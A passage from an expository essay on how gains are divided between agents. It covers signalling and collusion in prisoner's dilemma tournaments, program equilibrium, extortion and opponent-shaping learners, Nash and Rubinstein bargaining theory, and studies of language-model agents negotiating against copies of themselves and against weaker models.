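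In a game where players only need to coordinate, the improvement from signalling lasts, because nobody gains by departing from the better equilibrium. In a single prisoner's dilemma it is temporary, because a later mutant can give the signal and then defect. Two signallers get 3 each, but the mutant gets 5 against a signaller, so it spreads too, until the signal is worthless. The signal therefore needs some protection against fakes, or repeated play, which makes faking less profitable.

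In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton won a computer tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma by entering programs that could recognise each other. The organisers allowed multiple entries and gave every move a small chance of coming out wrong. The programs had no outside means of communication, so they identified each other by playing a specific sequence of moves at the start of each game (University of Southampton, 2004).

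In the team described in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), ordinary members then cooperated with each other and defected against outsiders. When they met the team's designated leader, they cooperated while it defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member 0. Against outsiders, the leader played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's last move. The winning leader scored 13% more than the best program from outside the team.

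The leader won because of its helpers, not because it played better. In the researchers' own noisy tests, tit-for-tat came sixth among eighteen programs when it had no team. With one helper, the team won 48% of tournaments, and with four it won 96%. The programs recognised each other as teammates and used that recognition to produce the most unequal split the game allows.

Noise makes a handshake harder to recognise. If one move in ten is wrong, a fifteen-move sequence is error-free only 21% of the time. For a second tournament in 2005, the team used a fifteen-move code that tolerates up to three errors. At the same error rate, the code is recognised 94% of the time, and a rival moving at random is mistaken for a member less than 2% of the time. The noise hurt the other programs more, because programs like tit-for-tat retaliate against accidental defections. In the tests, a team of three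 won 36% of tournaments without noise and 86% with it.

Rogers and colleagues also guarded against impostors. The leader had its own code, and ordinary members checked that a supposed teammate kept cooperating. Each pair of programs met only once, so a rival had little chance to learn the leader's code and exploit the members who obeyed it.

### Programs that read each other's code

An agent that can inspect and understand the code its rival will actually run can tell what the rival will do. Signals are less reliable because they are easy to copy. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyses a game in which two people each submit a program, and each program receives the other's text before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program cooperates if the rival's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both people submit this program, both programs cooperate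 and each person gets 3. If one person switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1, so the original pair is an equilibrium.

Cooperating only with a program whose text is identical to one's own is a fragile rule. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one of the programs would end the cooperation, as would rewording the same rule as "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two people therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Looser tests can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in which programs searched each other's text for particular words, and the winner contained the words but defected anyway.

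A program could instead judge its rival by what the rival does, for example by simulating it. Oesterheld's program avoids the endless regress described earlier by stopping the simulation at random. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates the rival playing against it and copies the rival's move. When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last, so the chain has 1/ε levels on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. A rival that always defects gets 5ε + (1 − ε) on average, which is only 1.2 at ε = 5%.

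Unlike players of matching pennies, these two programs can both forecast correctly, because each is trying to match the other's move.

### Cooperating on a measure of difference

Rivals can rarely read each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues studied a case where each agent sees only one number, which measures how different the two agents' policies are. An agent cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise.

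The example uses a slightly different prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates gives the rival 3 and a player who defects gets 1 for itself. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 4. Two people each choose a threshold for their agent. Each agent then sees the gap between the thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

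If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9. The agents are now less similar, with a gap of 0.1, so B cooperates only if its error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. A cooperates only if its own error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. A gains 0.2 by defecting more often but loses 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 because B also defects more often, so lowering its threshold leaves A worse off.

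Cooperation isn't guaranteed. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both sides choose it, and so is permanent defection.

The main theorem is that an outcome can occur in equilibrium, under some measure of difference, if and only if each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile rival. A measure with two values, "alike" and "not alike", is enough. Reading the rival's full code would allow no more cooperation. But the theorem also allows unequal outcomes, such as one agent always cooperating while the other does so two-thirds of the time, if the measure counts those two policies as alike.

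A second theorem guarantees an equal split under stricter conditions. The game must be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does, as in the example. The measure must treat both players the same way, never rate a copy of a policy as more different from it than another policy is, and give little information when its value is high. Then, in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, both players get the same payoff, because a player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

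This strongly supports the equality claim in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but the result depends on conditions such as both agents reliably recognising copies. If one agent sometimes misreads a copy as different, it will sometimes defect while the other cooperates, and will then get more despite having poorer information.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate with similar rivals. In their version of the dilemma, cooperating and defecting are complicated functions that a network has to learn, and the payoffs are −1 each for full cooperation and −5 each for full defection. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. When they started from random settings, they generally ended in mutual defection, and none of the 26 runs ended with both scoring better than −5. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar rivals until its rival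 does the same, so neither had an incentive to start.

The researchers then pretrained each network separately to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but unlearned some of that cooperation while adjusting to each other. In the end, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average. So learners can keep some cooperation once they have it, but these networks needed pretraining to find it.

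Larger errors need not reduce cooperation. If the errors double in size, both sides can double their thresholds and cooperate as often as before. The shape of the error distribution matters more. If the errors have no upper limit, full cooperation is never an equilibrium. If they follow a bell curve and the payoff for mutual cooperation is only 2, no equilibrium threshold is above the most likely error, so each agent cooperates at most half the time. Noise is more harmful if players can exploit it. When a player can sometimes fake a reading of zero difference, cooperation survives only if the fakes fail often enough.

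### Why repetition leaves the split open

Rivals who meet repeatedly can cooperate without being alike or reading each other's code, because each can punish the other later. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 each round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is ½ or more.

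The same threat can support many other arrangements. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can yield any pair of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff its rival could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma that lowest payoff is 1, which a player can secure by always defecting.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 70% of the time. With the usual payoffs, the second player averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 and the first only 2.1. The first player accepts this because defecting in response would lead to permanent defection by both and an average of 1. The result is equally stable if the players swap roles. Equal ability therefore ensures that every division favouring one player has a counterpart favouring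 the other, but it doesn't select the equal division. Bargaining theories need further assumptions to select it.

Equals can also fail to agree on an equilibrium. If A aims for an equilibrium that gives A 3.6 and B 2.1, while B expects 3 each, B will treat A's first planned defection as a breach and start punishing it. Both then average close to 1, which is worse for each of them than either arrangement.

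### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can impose an unequal division on its own. Their rule depends only on the last round. Call the player who uses it X and the rival Y. The rule gives the probability that X will cooperate next after each of the four possible outcomes: p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), where the first letter is X's last move and the second is Y's. Let v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD) be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome.

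Over a long game, there are two ways to work out how often X cooperates. One is to add up the rounds in which it did, v(CC) + v(CD). The other is to average its probability of cooperating next. Both must give the same answer, so

v(CC)[p(CC) − 1] + v(CD)[p(CD) − 1] + v(DC)p(DC) + v(DD)p(DD) = 0.

This is true whatever Y does, and X controls all four p's. If x and y are the payoffs in a round, X can make the number multiplying each v proportional to (x − 1) − 3(y − 1). The equation then says that X's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does. The rule below uses 1/26 as the constant of proportionality:

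| Last round (X, Y) | x − 1 | y − 1 | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Y always cooperates. X switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds on average. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91. X's average is 2.73 above the mutual-defection payoff and Y's is 0.91 above it, a ratio of three to one.

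Y scores highest by always cooperating. If Y always defects instead, both average 1 a round, which lowers Y's average by 0.91 and X's by 2.73. A longer memory or better forecasts of X's moves would not help Y, because the equation holds for every strategy Y could use. X's advantage comes from sticking to a fixed rule while Y adapts to it.

Two extortioners get only 1 each when they play each other, because each one's gain above 1 has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Either of them could get 1.91 by switching to full cooperation, so this isn't an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat is the same kind of rule with a factor of 1 instead of 3, and it gives both players equal average payoffs in a long game. A tit-for-tat player and an extortioner also get 1 each, because their gains above 1 have to be both equal and three to one, which again is possible only if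 both are zero.

### Learners that shape their rivals

A naive learner treats its rival's strategy as fixed and changes its own in whatever direction raises its payoff. Against the extortioner above, this tends to lead the learner towards full cooperation, and each increase in its payoff raises the extortioner's by three times as much.

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced a learner that takes its rival's learning into account, called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Let a and b be the two players' strategies and V_A and V_B their payoffs. A naive learner in A's position adjusts a to increase V_A(a, b). LOLA expects B to take a learning step of size η and adjusts a to increase

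V_A(a, b + η ∂V_B/∂b).

An agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) can choose a strategy that rewards its opponent for learning to cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners mostly ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners usually arrived at something like tit-for-tat. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a tournament against several other learning methods.

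Later shapers exploited naive learners more thoroughly. The method in Lu and colleagues' *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) learned an extortion strategy like Press and Dyson's in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated with another shaper of the same kind. One program can thus exploit an otherwise similar one that learns by a different method, though the two can split the gains equally if they learn the same way.

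Shapers don't always cooperate. LOLA models its rival as a naive learner, which is wrong when the rival also uses LOLA. In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2019), Letcher and colleagues found that two LOLA learners can both do worse because each acts as if the other will give way, and they designed a variant to prevent this. Oesterheld and colleagues tried LOLA on their similarity game with 128 combinations of settings. Only six produced partial cooperation in at least three of five runs, and even with those six, success depended on the random starting point.

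*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2024) suggests how extortion can turn into cooperation. The shapers in the study learned to extort naive learners. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, each shaped the other towards cooperating. Extortioners with fixed strategies would have stayed at a payoff of 1 each, but learners can revise their demands. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a similar process in sequence models, the type of network behind language models, trained against varied opponents. The models learned to adapt to an opponent during a game, which made them open to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other led to cooperation.

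### When the better predictor does worse

All these shapers gain by anticipating how a rival will respond, but in some games that ability is a weakness. The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses one that Soares and Fallenstein took from Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise they both get nothing.

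One player is a person and the other is a program that can predict the person perfectly. The person reasons that if they write 9, the program will predict this and write 1, since $1 is better than nothing. So the person writes 9 and the program writes 1. The person only needs to know that the program predicts well and will choose the best response to its prediction, so they don't need to simulate it.

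Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium of this game. With prediction, the players end up at the one that favours the player who doesn't react. The outcome would be the same if the person showed their number and left the room before the program chose. A commenter on the post observes that a rock resting on a car's accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at Chicken.

The threat to write 9 works only if the predictor learns of it in time and predicts that the person will carry it out. Someone who secretly writes 9 against a rival who writes 5 gets nothing. Once the program has chosen 1, the person has no reason to change, because 9 is the best reply. But if the program might still write 5, the person would rather switch to 5 than get nothing, so the threat needs backing, such as a number already handed in or a program that its owner can't alter.

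The predictor can make a commitment too. If everyone knows that it always writes 5, nobody gains by writing 9. If a rival writes 9 anyway, sticking to 5 costs the predictor $1 and the rival $9. In a repeated game, that loss may well be worth taking. Suppose one refusal is enough to make the rival ask for 5 in every later round. Refusing is then worth 5δ/(1 − δ) and giving in forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), so any predictor with a discount factor above 0.2 should refuse.

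Suppose two equals splitting $10 decide at the same moment whether to commit to demanding $9. If both commit, both get nothing. If only one does, the other sees it and asks for $1, and if neither does, they ask for $5 each. When the rival commits with probability c, committing pays 9(1 − c) dollars on average and holding back pays c + 5(1 − c). The two are equal at c = 0.8. In the equilibrium where both players commit with this probability, they deadlock 64% of the time and average $1.80 each, compared with the $5 each would get if neither committed.

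Even an imperfect predictor can be worse off for its ability. Suppose it forecasts whether the person will write 9 or 5 and is right with probability q, whichever the person writes. It then writes 1 if it forecasts 9, and 5 if it forecasts 5. Writing 5 always pays the person $5, and writing 9 pays $9 × q on average, so the person should write 9 once q exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. At 55% accuracy, the person writes 5 and the predictor averages $3.20. At 60%, the person writes 9 and the predictor averages $0.60. This small improvement hurts the predictor only because the person knows about it, so the predictor would do better to keep its accuracy secret.

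## How the gains are divided, and how far a small difference moves the split

Two rivals splitting $10 can agree on any division that gives each of them something, and by the folk theorem, meeting repeatedly doesn't narrow the range. Economists narrow it either by listing the properties a reasonable division should have or by working out what happens when the two sides exchange offers and lose something by waiting.

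### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash took the first approach in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He assumed two highly rational bargainers who are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. Each possible deal has a utility for each bargainer, a number that shows how much that bargainer wants it compared with other deals and with gambles between deals. Nash set the utility of the disagreement point at zero, so u_A and u_B measure what A and B gain by making a deal.

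He then required the solution to have three properties:

- The bargainers never settle on a deal if another would be better for both.
- If some deals they wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.
- If the set of possible gains looks the same with A and B swapped, they gain equally.

The only rule with all three properties is to choose the deal that maximises the product u_A × u_B. Utility has no natural unit, so Nash's proof can rescale both utilities to make the deal with the largest product worth 1 to each side. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a gamble with a small chance of that deal, and otherwise the deal worth 1 to each, would have a product above 1. Nash then adds imaginary deals until the set is symmetric, keeping every total at or below 2. In this larger set, the first and third properties pick out the deal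 worth 1 to each. The second property ensures that removing the imaginary deals doesn't change the choice.

If A and B care only about money and A gets x dollars of a $10 split, the product is x(10 − x), which is largest when each gets $5. The equal split comes from the third property, the symmetry axiom, which Nash describes as expressing equal bargaining skill. Nash therefore assumes a version of the equality claim rather than proving it.

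Equally skilled bargainers may still get different amounts of money. Suppose A dislikes risk so much that a sure $2.50 is as good as an even chance of $10, which is true if A's utility is the square root of the money. The product is then √x(10 − x), and A gets only $3.33. A small difference in attitude to risk moves the split by a small amount. If A values an even chance of $10 at $4.82, A gets $4.87.

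Without money, it may not be clear what an equal split would be. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter nine items. In the solution, Bill trades a book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. The larger number doesn't necessarily mean Bill gained more, because doubling Jack's utility scale would turn the 5 into 10 without changing the deal.

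Theorists often allow for unequal skill by dropping the symmetry axiom and maximising u_A^α × u_B^(1−α), where α is a weight between 0 and 1. When the bargainers care only about money, A gets the fraction α of the gains, so a weight of 0.51 gives A $5.10 of the $10. But the weight is then just another name for A's share, and the theory doesn't relate it to anything measurable about A, such as how well A forecasts B's moves.

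In Nash's solution, a party that improves its disagreement point gains half the improvement. Suppose A and B are dividing $10, and without a deal A can get d_A and B can get d_B. They first receive those amounts and then split what is left equally, so A gets 5 + (d_A − d_B)/2. An alternative worth 20 cents raises A's share from $5.00 to $5.10. If the rice seller described earlier can get $1.10 on the open market instead of $1.00, the price of the bag rises from $1.50 to $1.55.

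### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) takes the second approach. A proposes how to divide a sum worth 1. B either accepts or waits one round and makes a counteroffer, which A can accept or reject in the same way. They can continue indefinitely, but each round of delay multiplies A's payoff by δ_A and B's by δ_B.

Rubinstein looked for perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy is the best reply at every stage, including stages they never reach. This excludes empty threats. A can't get 90% by threatening to reject anything less, because if B offered 60%, A would rather take it than wait.

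Let x be A's share when A makes the offer and y be B's share when B makes the offer. By rejecting A's offer, B can get y a round later, which is worth δ_B y now. A therefore offers exactly δ_B y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ_B y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ_A x. Combining the two gives

x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B).

This derivation assumes that A gets the same x every time it makes an offer. Rubinstein proved that no other division is possible in a perfect equilibrium, and the economist Rasmusen (2001) credits an easier proof to John Sutton. Let M be the most that A could get as proposer in any perfect equilibrium. B never has to offer A more than δ_A M, so B gets at least 1 − δ_A M when proposing. A must then leave B at least δ_B(1 − δ_A M), so M is at most 1 − δ_B(1 − δ_A M). Solving for M shows that it is at most x. The same argument shows that the least A could get is no smaller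 than x, so A gets exactly x.

The two sides agree in the first round because each can perfectly forecast what the other will accept. Since both can do this, neither gains an advantage from it. The split depends on how patient each side is and who makes the first offer.

When both agents have the same discount factor δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the gains, which is 52.6% at δ = 0.9 and 50.3% at δ = 0.99. If A's discount factor is 0.90 and B's is 0.89, A gets 55.3% when A proposes first and 49.7% when B does. Making the first offer therefore affects A's share more here than the 0.01 difference in patience.

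Who makes the first offer matters less as the time between offers shrinks. If A's payoff loses value at a rate r_A a year and B's at a rate r_B, A's share approaches r_B/(r_A + r_B) as that time approaches zero. With rates of 5% for A and 5.5% for B, A gets 5.5/10.5, or 52.4%, and B gets 47.6%. B's rate is a tenth higher than A's, which moves the split 2.4 percentage points from even.

The shift is proportional to the difference in how fast the payoffs lose value, which can be large even when the discount factors look alike. If δ_A is 0.999 and δ_B is 0.99, the factors differ by less than 1%. But B loses 1% of its payoff with each round of delay and A loses only 0.1%, so A gets 91% of the gains when proposing first.

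Rubinstein's model also shows that a better alternative may not increase a bargainer's share. Suppose two equally patient bargainers are splitting $10 with rapid offers, so each can expect about $5, and B learns that it could walk away and get $2 elsewhere. B would lose by leaving, so A has no reason to offer more. If the alternative were worth $5.50, B would get $5.50. Nash's solution gives B $6 with the $2 alternative, which makes sense if B is left with the $2 when talks fail against both sides' wishes, but not if B can only get it by choosing to quit.

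### A fixed cost for each round

Rubinstein also analysed a version in which each round of delay costs each side a fixed amount instead of a fraction of its payoff. Suppose A and B are again splitting $10, and each extra round costs A 10 cents and B 11 cents. Although their costs differ by only one cent, A gets the whole $10 if A makes the first offer, and $9.90 if B does.

If both costs are exactly 10 cents, the split need not be equal either. Any division that gives the first proposer between 10 cents and $10 can be a perfect equilibrium. This is the clearest case in bargaining theory of a small difference deciding the outcome, because any difference between the costs, however slight, would determine the split.

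Working backwards shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose A expects to get $5 by making an offer in round 3. In round 2, B only needs to offer A $4.90, because waiting would cost A 10 cents, so B would keep $5.10. In round 1, A only needs to offer B $4.99, because waiting would cost B 11 cents, so A keeps $5.01. But A is in the same position in round 3 as in round 1, so A should expect $5.01 in round 3 too, which means getting $5.02 in round 1. Repeating this reasoning raises A's share until it reaches the full $10.

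Now suppose that delay costs A 5% of its payoff each round and B 5.5%, with no fixed costs. If A expects $5 in round 3, the same steps give A $5.04 in round 1. If A expects $9 in round 3, they give A $8.63 in round 1. If we repeat the steps, A's payoff settles at $5.38 from either starting point.

In the discounting model, the split changes smoothly because a bigger share makes waiting more expensive. At 5% a round, a side that expects $9 loses 45 cents by waiting, and a side that expects $1 loses 5 cents. As A's share grows, A becomes keener to settle, until both sides lose about the same amount by waiting a round. With fixed costs, A loses 10 cents by waiting whether it expects $1 or $9, so nothing offsets its advantage. Rasmusen explains equal splits with a similar mechanism, in a model where being tough risks a breakdown. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown,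 so it has less reason to be tough.

The extreme result with fixed costs also requires that the talks could go on for a very long time. Suppose they must end after 100 rounds and B makes the last offer. In round 100, B can demand the whole $10, because A's only alternative is nothing. In round 99, A can keep 11 cents, the amount B would lose by waiting. Each earlier pair of rounds adds one cent to A's share, so in round 1 A can keep only 60 cents. The limit would have to be about 2,000 rounds for A's lower costs to outweigh B's advantage from making the last offer.

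Some discounting can also restore the smooth result. If the costs are 10 and 11 cents and both sides have a discount factor of 0.99, A gets $5.58 when proposing first, compared with $5.08 if both costs are 10 cents. If the discount factor is 0.999, A gets all $10. A side that expects $5 loses 5 cents a round to discounting at 0.99, which is large compared with the one-cent difference in costs, but only half a cent at 0.999.

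This could matter for software agents, which can exchange offers within seconds and so lose almost nothing to discounting, while each message may cost a fixed amount of computing. In theory, an agent with slightly cheaper messages could get nearly everything if there were no limit on the number of rounds. Nobody charged the agents for messages in the experiments below, so they don't test this. (Fixed costs also drive wars of attrition, in which both sides pay until one gives up, but in Rubinstein's model they agree before paying anything.)

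### Models bargaining with copies of themselves

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* is based on 9,840 negotiations among nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the Qwen models). The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it for 60. They take turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and get nothing if they don't agree. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low, but the prompts tell each agent both discount factors.

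When each model played against itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's three models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Individual models ranged from 38% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for Qwen3-Max, which accounts for much of Alibaba's high average. The buyer's private information might explain why a split is unequal, but it can't explain why models in the same position split the gains so differently. The three providers ranked in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers, and when the prompts didn't mention discounting.

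More patient models got a larger share of the gains, as theory predicts, but the effect was smaller than predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the gains, but it got 40%. With the two factors reversed, theory predicted about 91%, and the buyer got 71%. The models' shares changed about two-fifths as much as predicted, so the splits were closer to equal. Making the first offer mattered little, since buyers got 54.1% when they made it and 52.8% when they didn't.

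According to the study, announced patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The analysis's four factors (patience, the model's capability tier, who makes the first offer, and whether demand is high or low) together explain about 15% of the total variation, so patience explains about 14%. The model's provider isn't one of the four, so the 90% figure doesn't show that patience matters more than provider. The differences in patience were also large. Waiting one round reduces an agent's payoff by 60% at a discount factor of 0.4 and by 10% at 0.9.

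The models also took longer to agree than theory predicts, averaging 2.98 rounds instead of 1.25. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but after discounting they kept only 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% in theory. Two copies of Qwen3-Max averaged 3.75 rounds and kept only 51%.

In Nash's solution, two bargainers who care only about money split the gains equally, whatever their size. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found that the split did depend on size when Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each traded with itself. The gap between the seller's and buyer's private values ranged from 10 to 90. The seller got more when it was small, and the buyer got more when it was large. The advantage changed sides at a gap of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini.

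The seller's opening offer may partly explain this. In 100 further games per model, Ríos and colleagues found that the seller's first price strongly predicted the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Sellers also tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost them. When the opening price is fixed, the seller's share of the gap shrinks as the gap grows.

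*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how four small OpenAI models and people bargained over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the two limits. Each model played 100 games against itself, and the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. Two of the models had a median of $225,000, a price at which the seller gains nothing.

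The researchers then described one side or both as strong or weak, with better or worse alternatives and less or more time pressure. The models mostly failed to respond sensibly. GPT-4.1-nano's median price was close to $235,000 in all six scenarios when the prompt included details about the house, and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000 in all six. (These are the prices in the paper's table. Its text counts fewer results at the extremes.)

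The prompts could explain some of this. The published buyer prompts give a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum, so a buyer that insists on this price may just be following instructions. The scenarios also describe the alternatives in words and leave both price limits unchanged. If those limits are the disagreement point, Nash's solution is $230,000 in every scenario. The experiment shows that these models respond poorly to descriptions of bargaining power, but it doesn't measure how much a slightly better alternative is worth.

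### Stronger models against weaker ones

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put unequal models in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then bargained for them over Slack without asking for approval. Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

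Because many items sold in more than one market, Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so these are differences of about 13% and 12%. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

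Both price differences are statistically significant, but the comparison only includes items that sold. Anthropic notes that the estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Prices alone don't show how the gains were divided. A difference of $2.68 is more than half the gains if a trade gains the two sides $5 in total, but about a twentieth if it gains them $50.

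The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, and the survey is too small to settle whether people could tell the difference.

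The choice of model mattered more than the agents' instructions. Agents for people who wanted aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices or sell significantly more, once Anthropic accounted for those people's higher asking prices.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. The baseline was the average price when two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained with each other. Replacing the seller with one of three weaker models lowered that price by 7–14%, and replacing the buyer instead raised it by 1–2%. A 14% fall can remove most of a seller's profit. For example, if an item costs the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, the profit falls from $20 to $6.

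These averages come from only 39 cases that every pair of models completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so property dominates them. But Zhu and colleagues also ran a tournament among six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and larger models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

A weaker agent can do worse than it would with no deal. Some sellers in the study accepted less than the item cost them, and some buyers exceeded their budgets. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the prompts told agents to reject loss-making contracts. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, one side still made a loss in 19.2% of negotiations with the weakest tier of models, 0.6% with the middle tier and none with the strongest. Nash and Rubinstein both assume that bargainers never accept less than they could get by walking away.

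### Whether the more capable model gets more

Anthropic and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models get better prices. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reaches a less simple conclusion, that the more capable model gets more within one provider's range, but that across providers, a model's provider predicts the split better than its capability rank. The study's results for two OpenAI models show the pattern within a provider. The table gives the buyer's share of the gains:

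| | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **Buyer: GPT-5-mini** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Using GPT-5.2, the stronger model, raises a side's share of the gains whether that side is buying or selling and whichever model it faces. But the increase depends on the opponent. Upgrading the buyer to GPT-5.2 adds 2.7 percentage points to its share against a GPT-5.2 seller and 10.4 against a GPT-5-mini seller.

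The conflict comes from the matches between each provider's best model. Gemini-3-Pro did well as both buyer and seller. Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer but kept only 27.3% of the gains as a seller, the lowest share of the three. Because all three are flagship models, the study concludes that a provider's bargaining style can override capability.

Each "flagship" is the best model its provider offered in the study, but the three may not be equally capable, and the study doesn't compare them on a common scale. Gemini-3-Pro may have won because it was more capable, because it had a more effective bargaining style, or both. It opened by claiming 82–92% of the gains, while Qwen3-Max, when selling, tended to respond passively with prices a little above cost.

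Much of the apparent disagreement also comes from treating the two roles separately. Buyers got more than half the gains in five of the six match-ups between flagships, so a low share as a seller partly reflects the role. Averaging each model's share over both roles removes this, like swapping seats in the lopsided version of matching pennies:

| Pair | Average share of the first model | Average share of the second |
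|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | 59% | 41% |
| Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 54% | 46% |

Among the flagships, Gemini-3-Pro consistently ranks first, GPT-5.2 second and Qwen3-Max third. In all four pairs, the better bargainer gets somewhat more than half, and the other gets over 40%. The results look much more like the discounting model, where an advantage shifts the split, than the fixed-cost model, where it determines the whole split.

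Models with similar scores on general benchmarks can still differ widely in bargaining ability. Ríos and colleagues had six models play each other as buyers and sellers. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse at bargaining than GPT-4.1, although the two have similar benchmark scores. Performance could also depend on the role. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles.

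Shah and colleagues go further and claim that better models don't negotiate better. Their evidence comes entirely from models playing copies of themselves, where upgrading the model improves both sides at once, so the results can't show whether the stronger of two different models gets more. They show only that the four models tested, all small, didn't adapt or settle at the midpoint as people did.

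In all the studies that pair unequal models, a clearly stronger model usually gets more than a weaker one from the same provider. They provide much less evidence about small differences, because the gaps they test are large. Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's frontier model and Haiku 4.5 its smallest, and the largest Qwen2.5 model in the tournament had 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. None of the studies measured how the split changes as two models become nearly equal, so the results don't rule out a sudden jump near equality like the one in the fixed-cost model.

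None of the experiments let an agent's gains from one negotiation improve its position in the next. Anthropic asks whether better agents would compound existing economic inequalities, but each of its four markets ran once, and everyone started with $100.

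## Contests for a single prize

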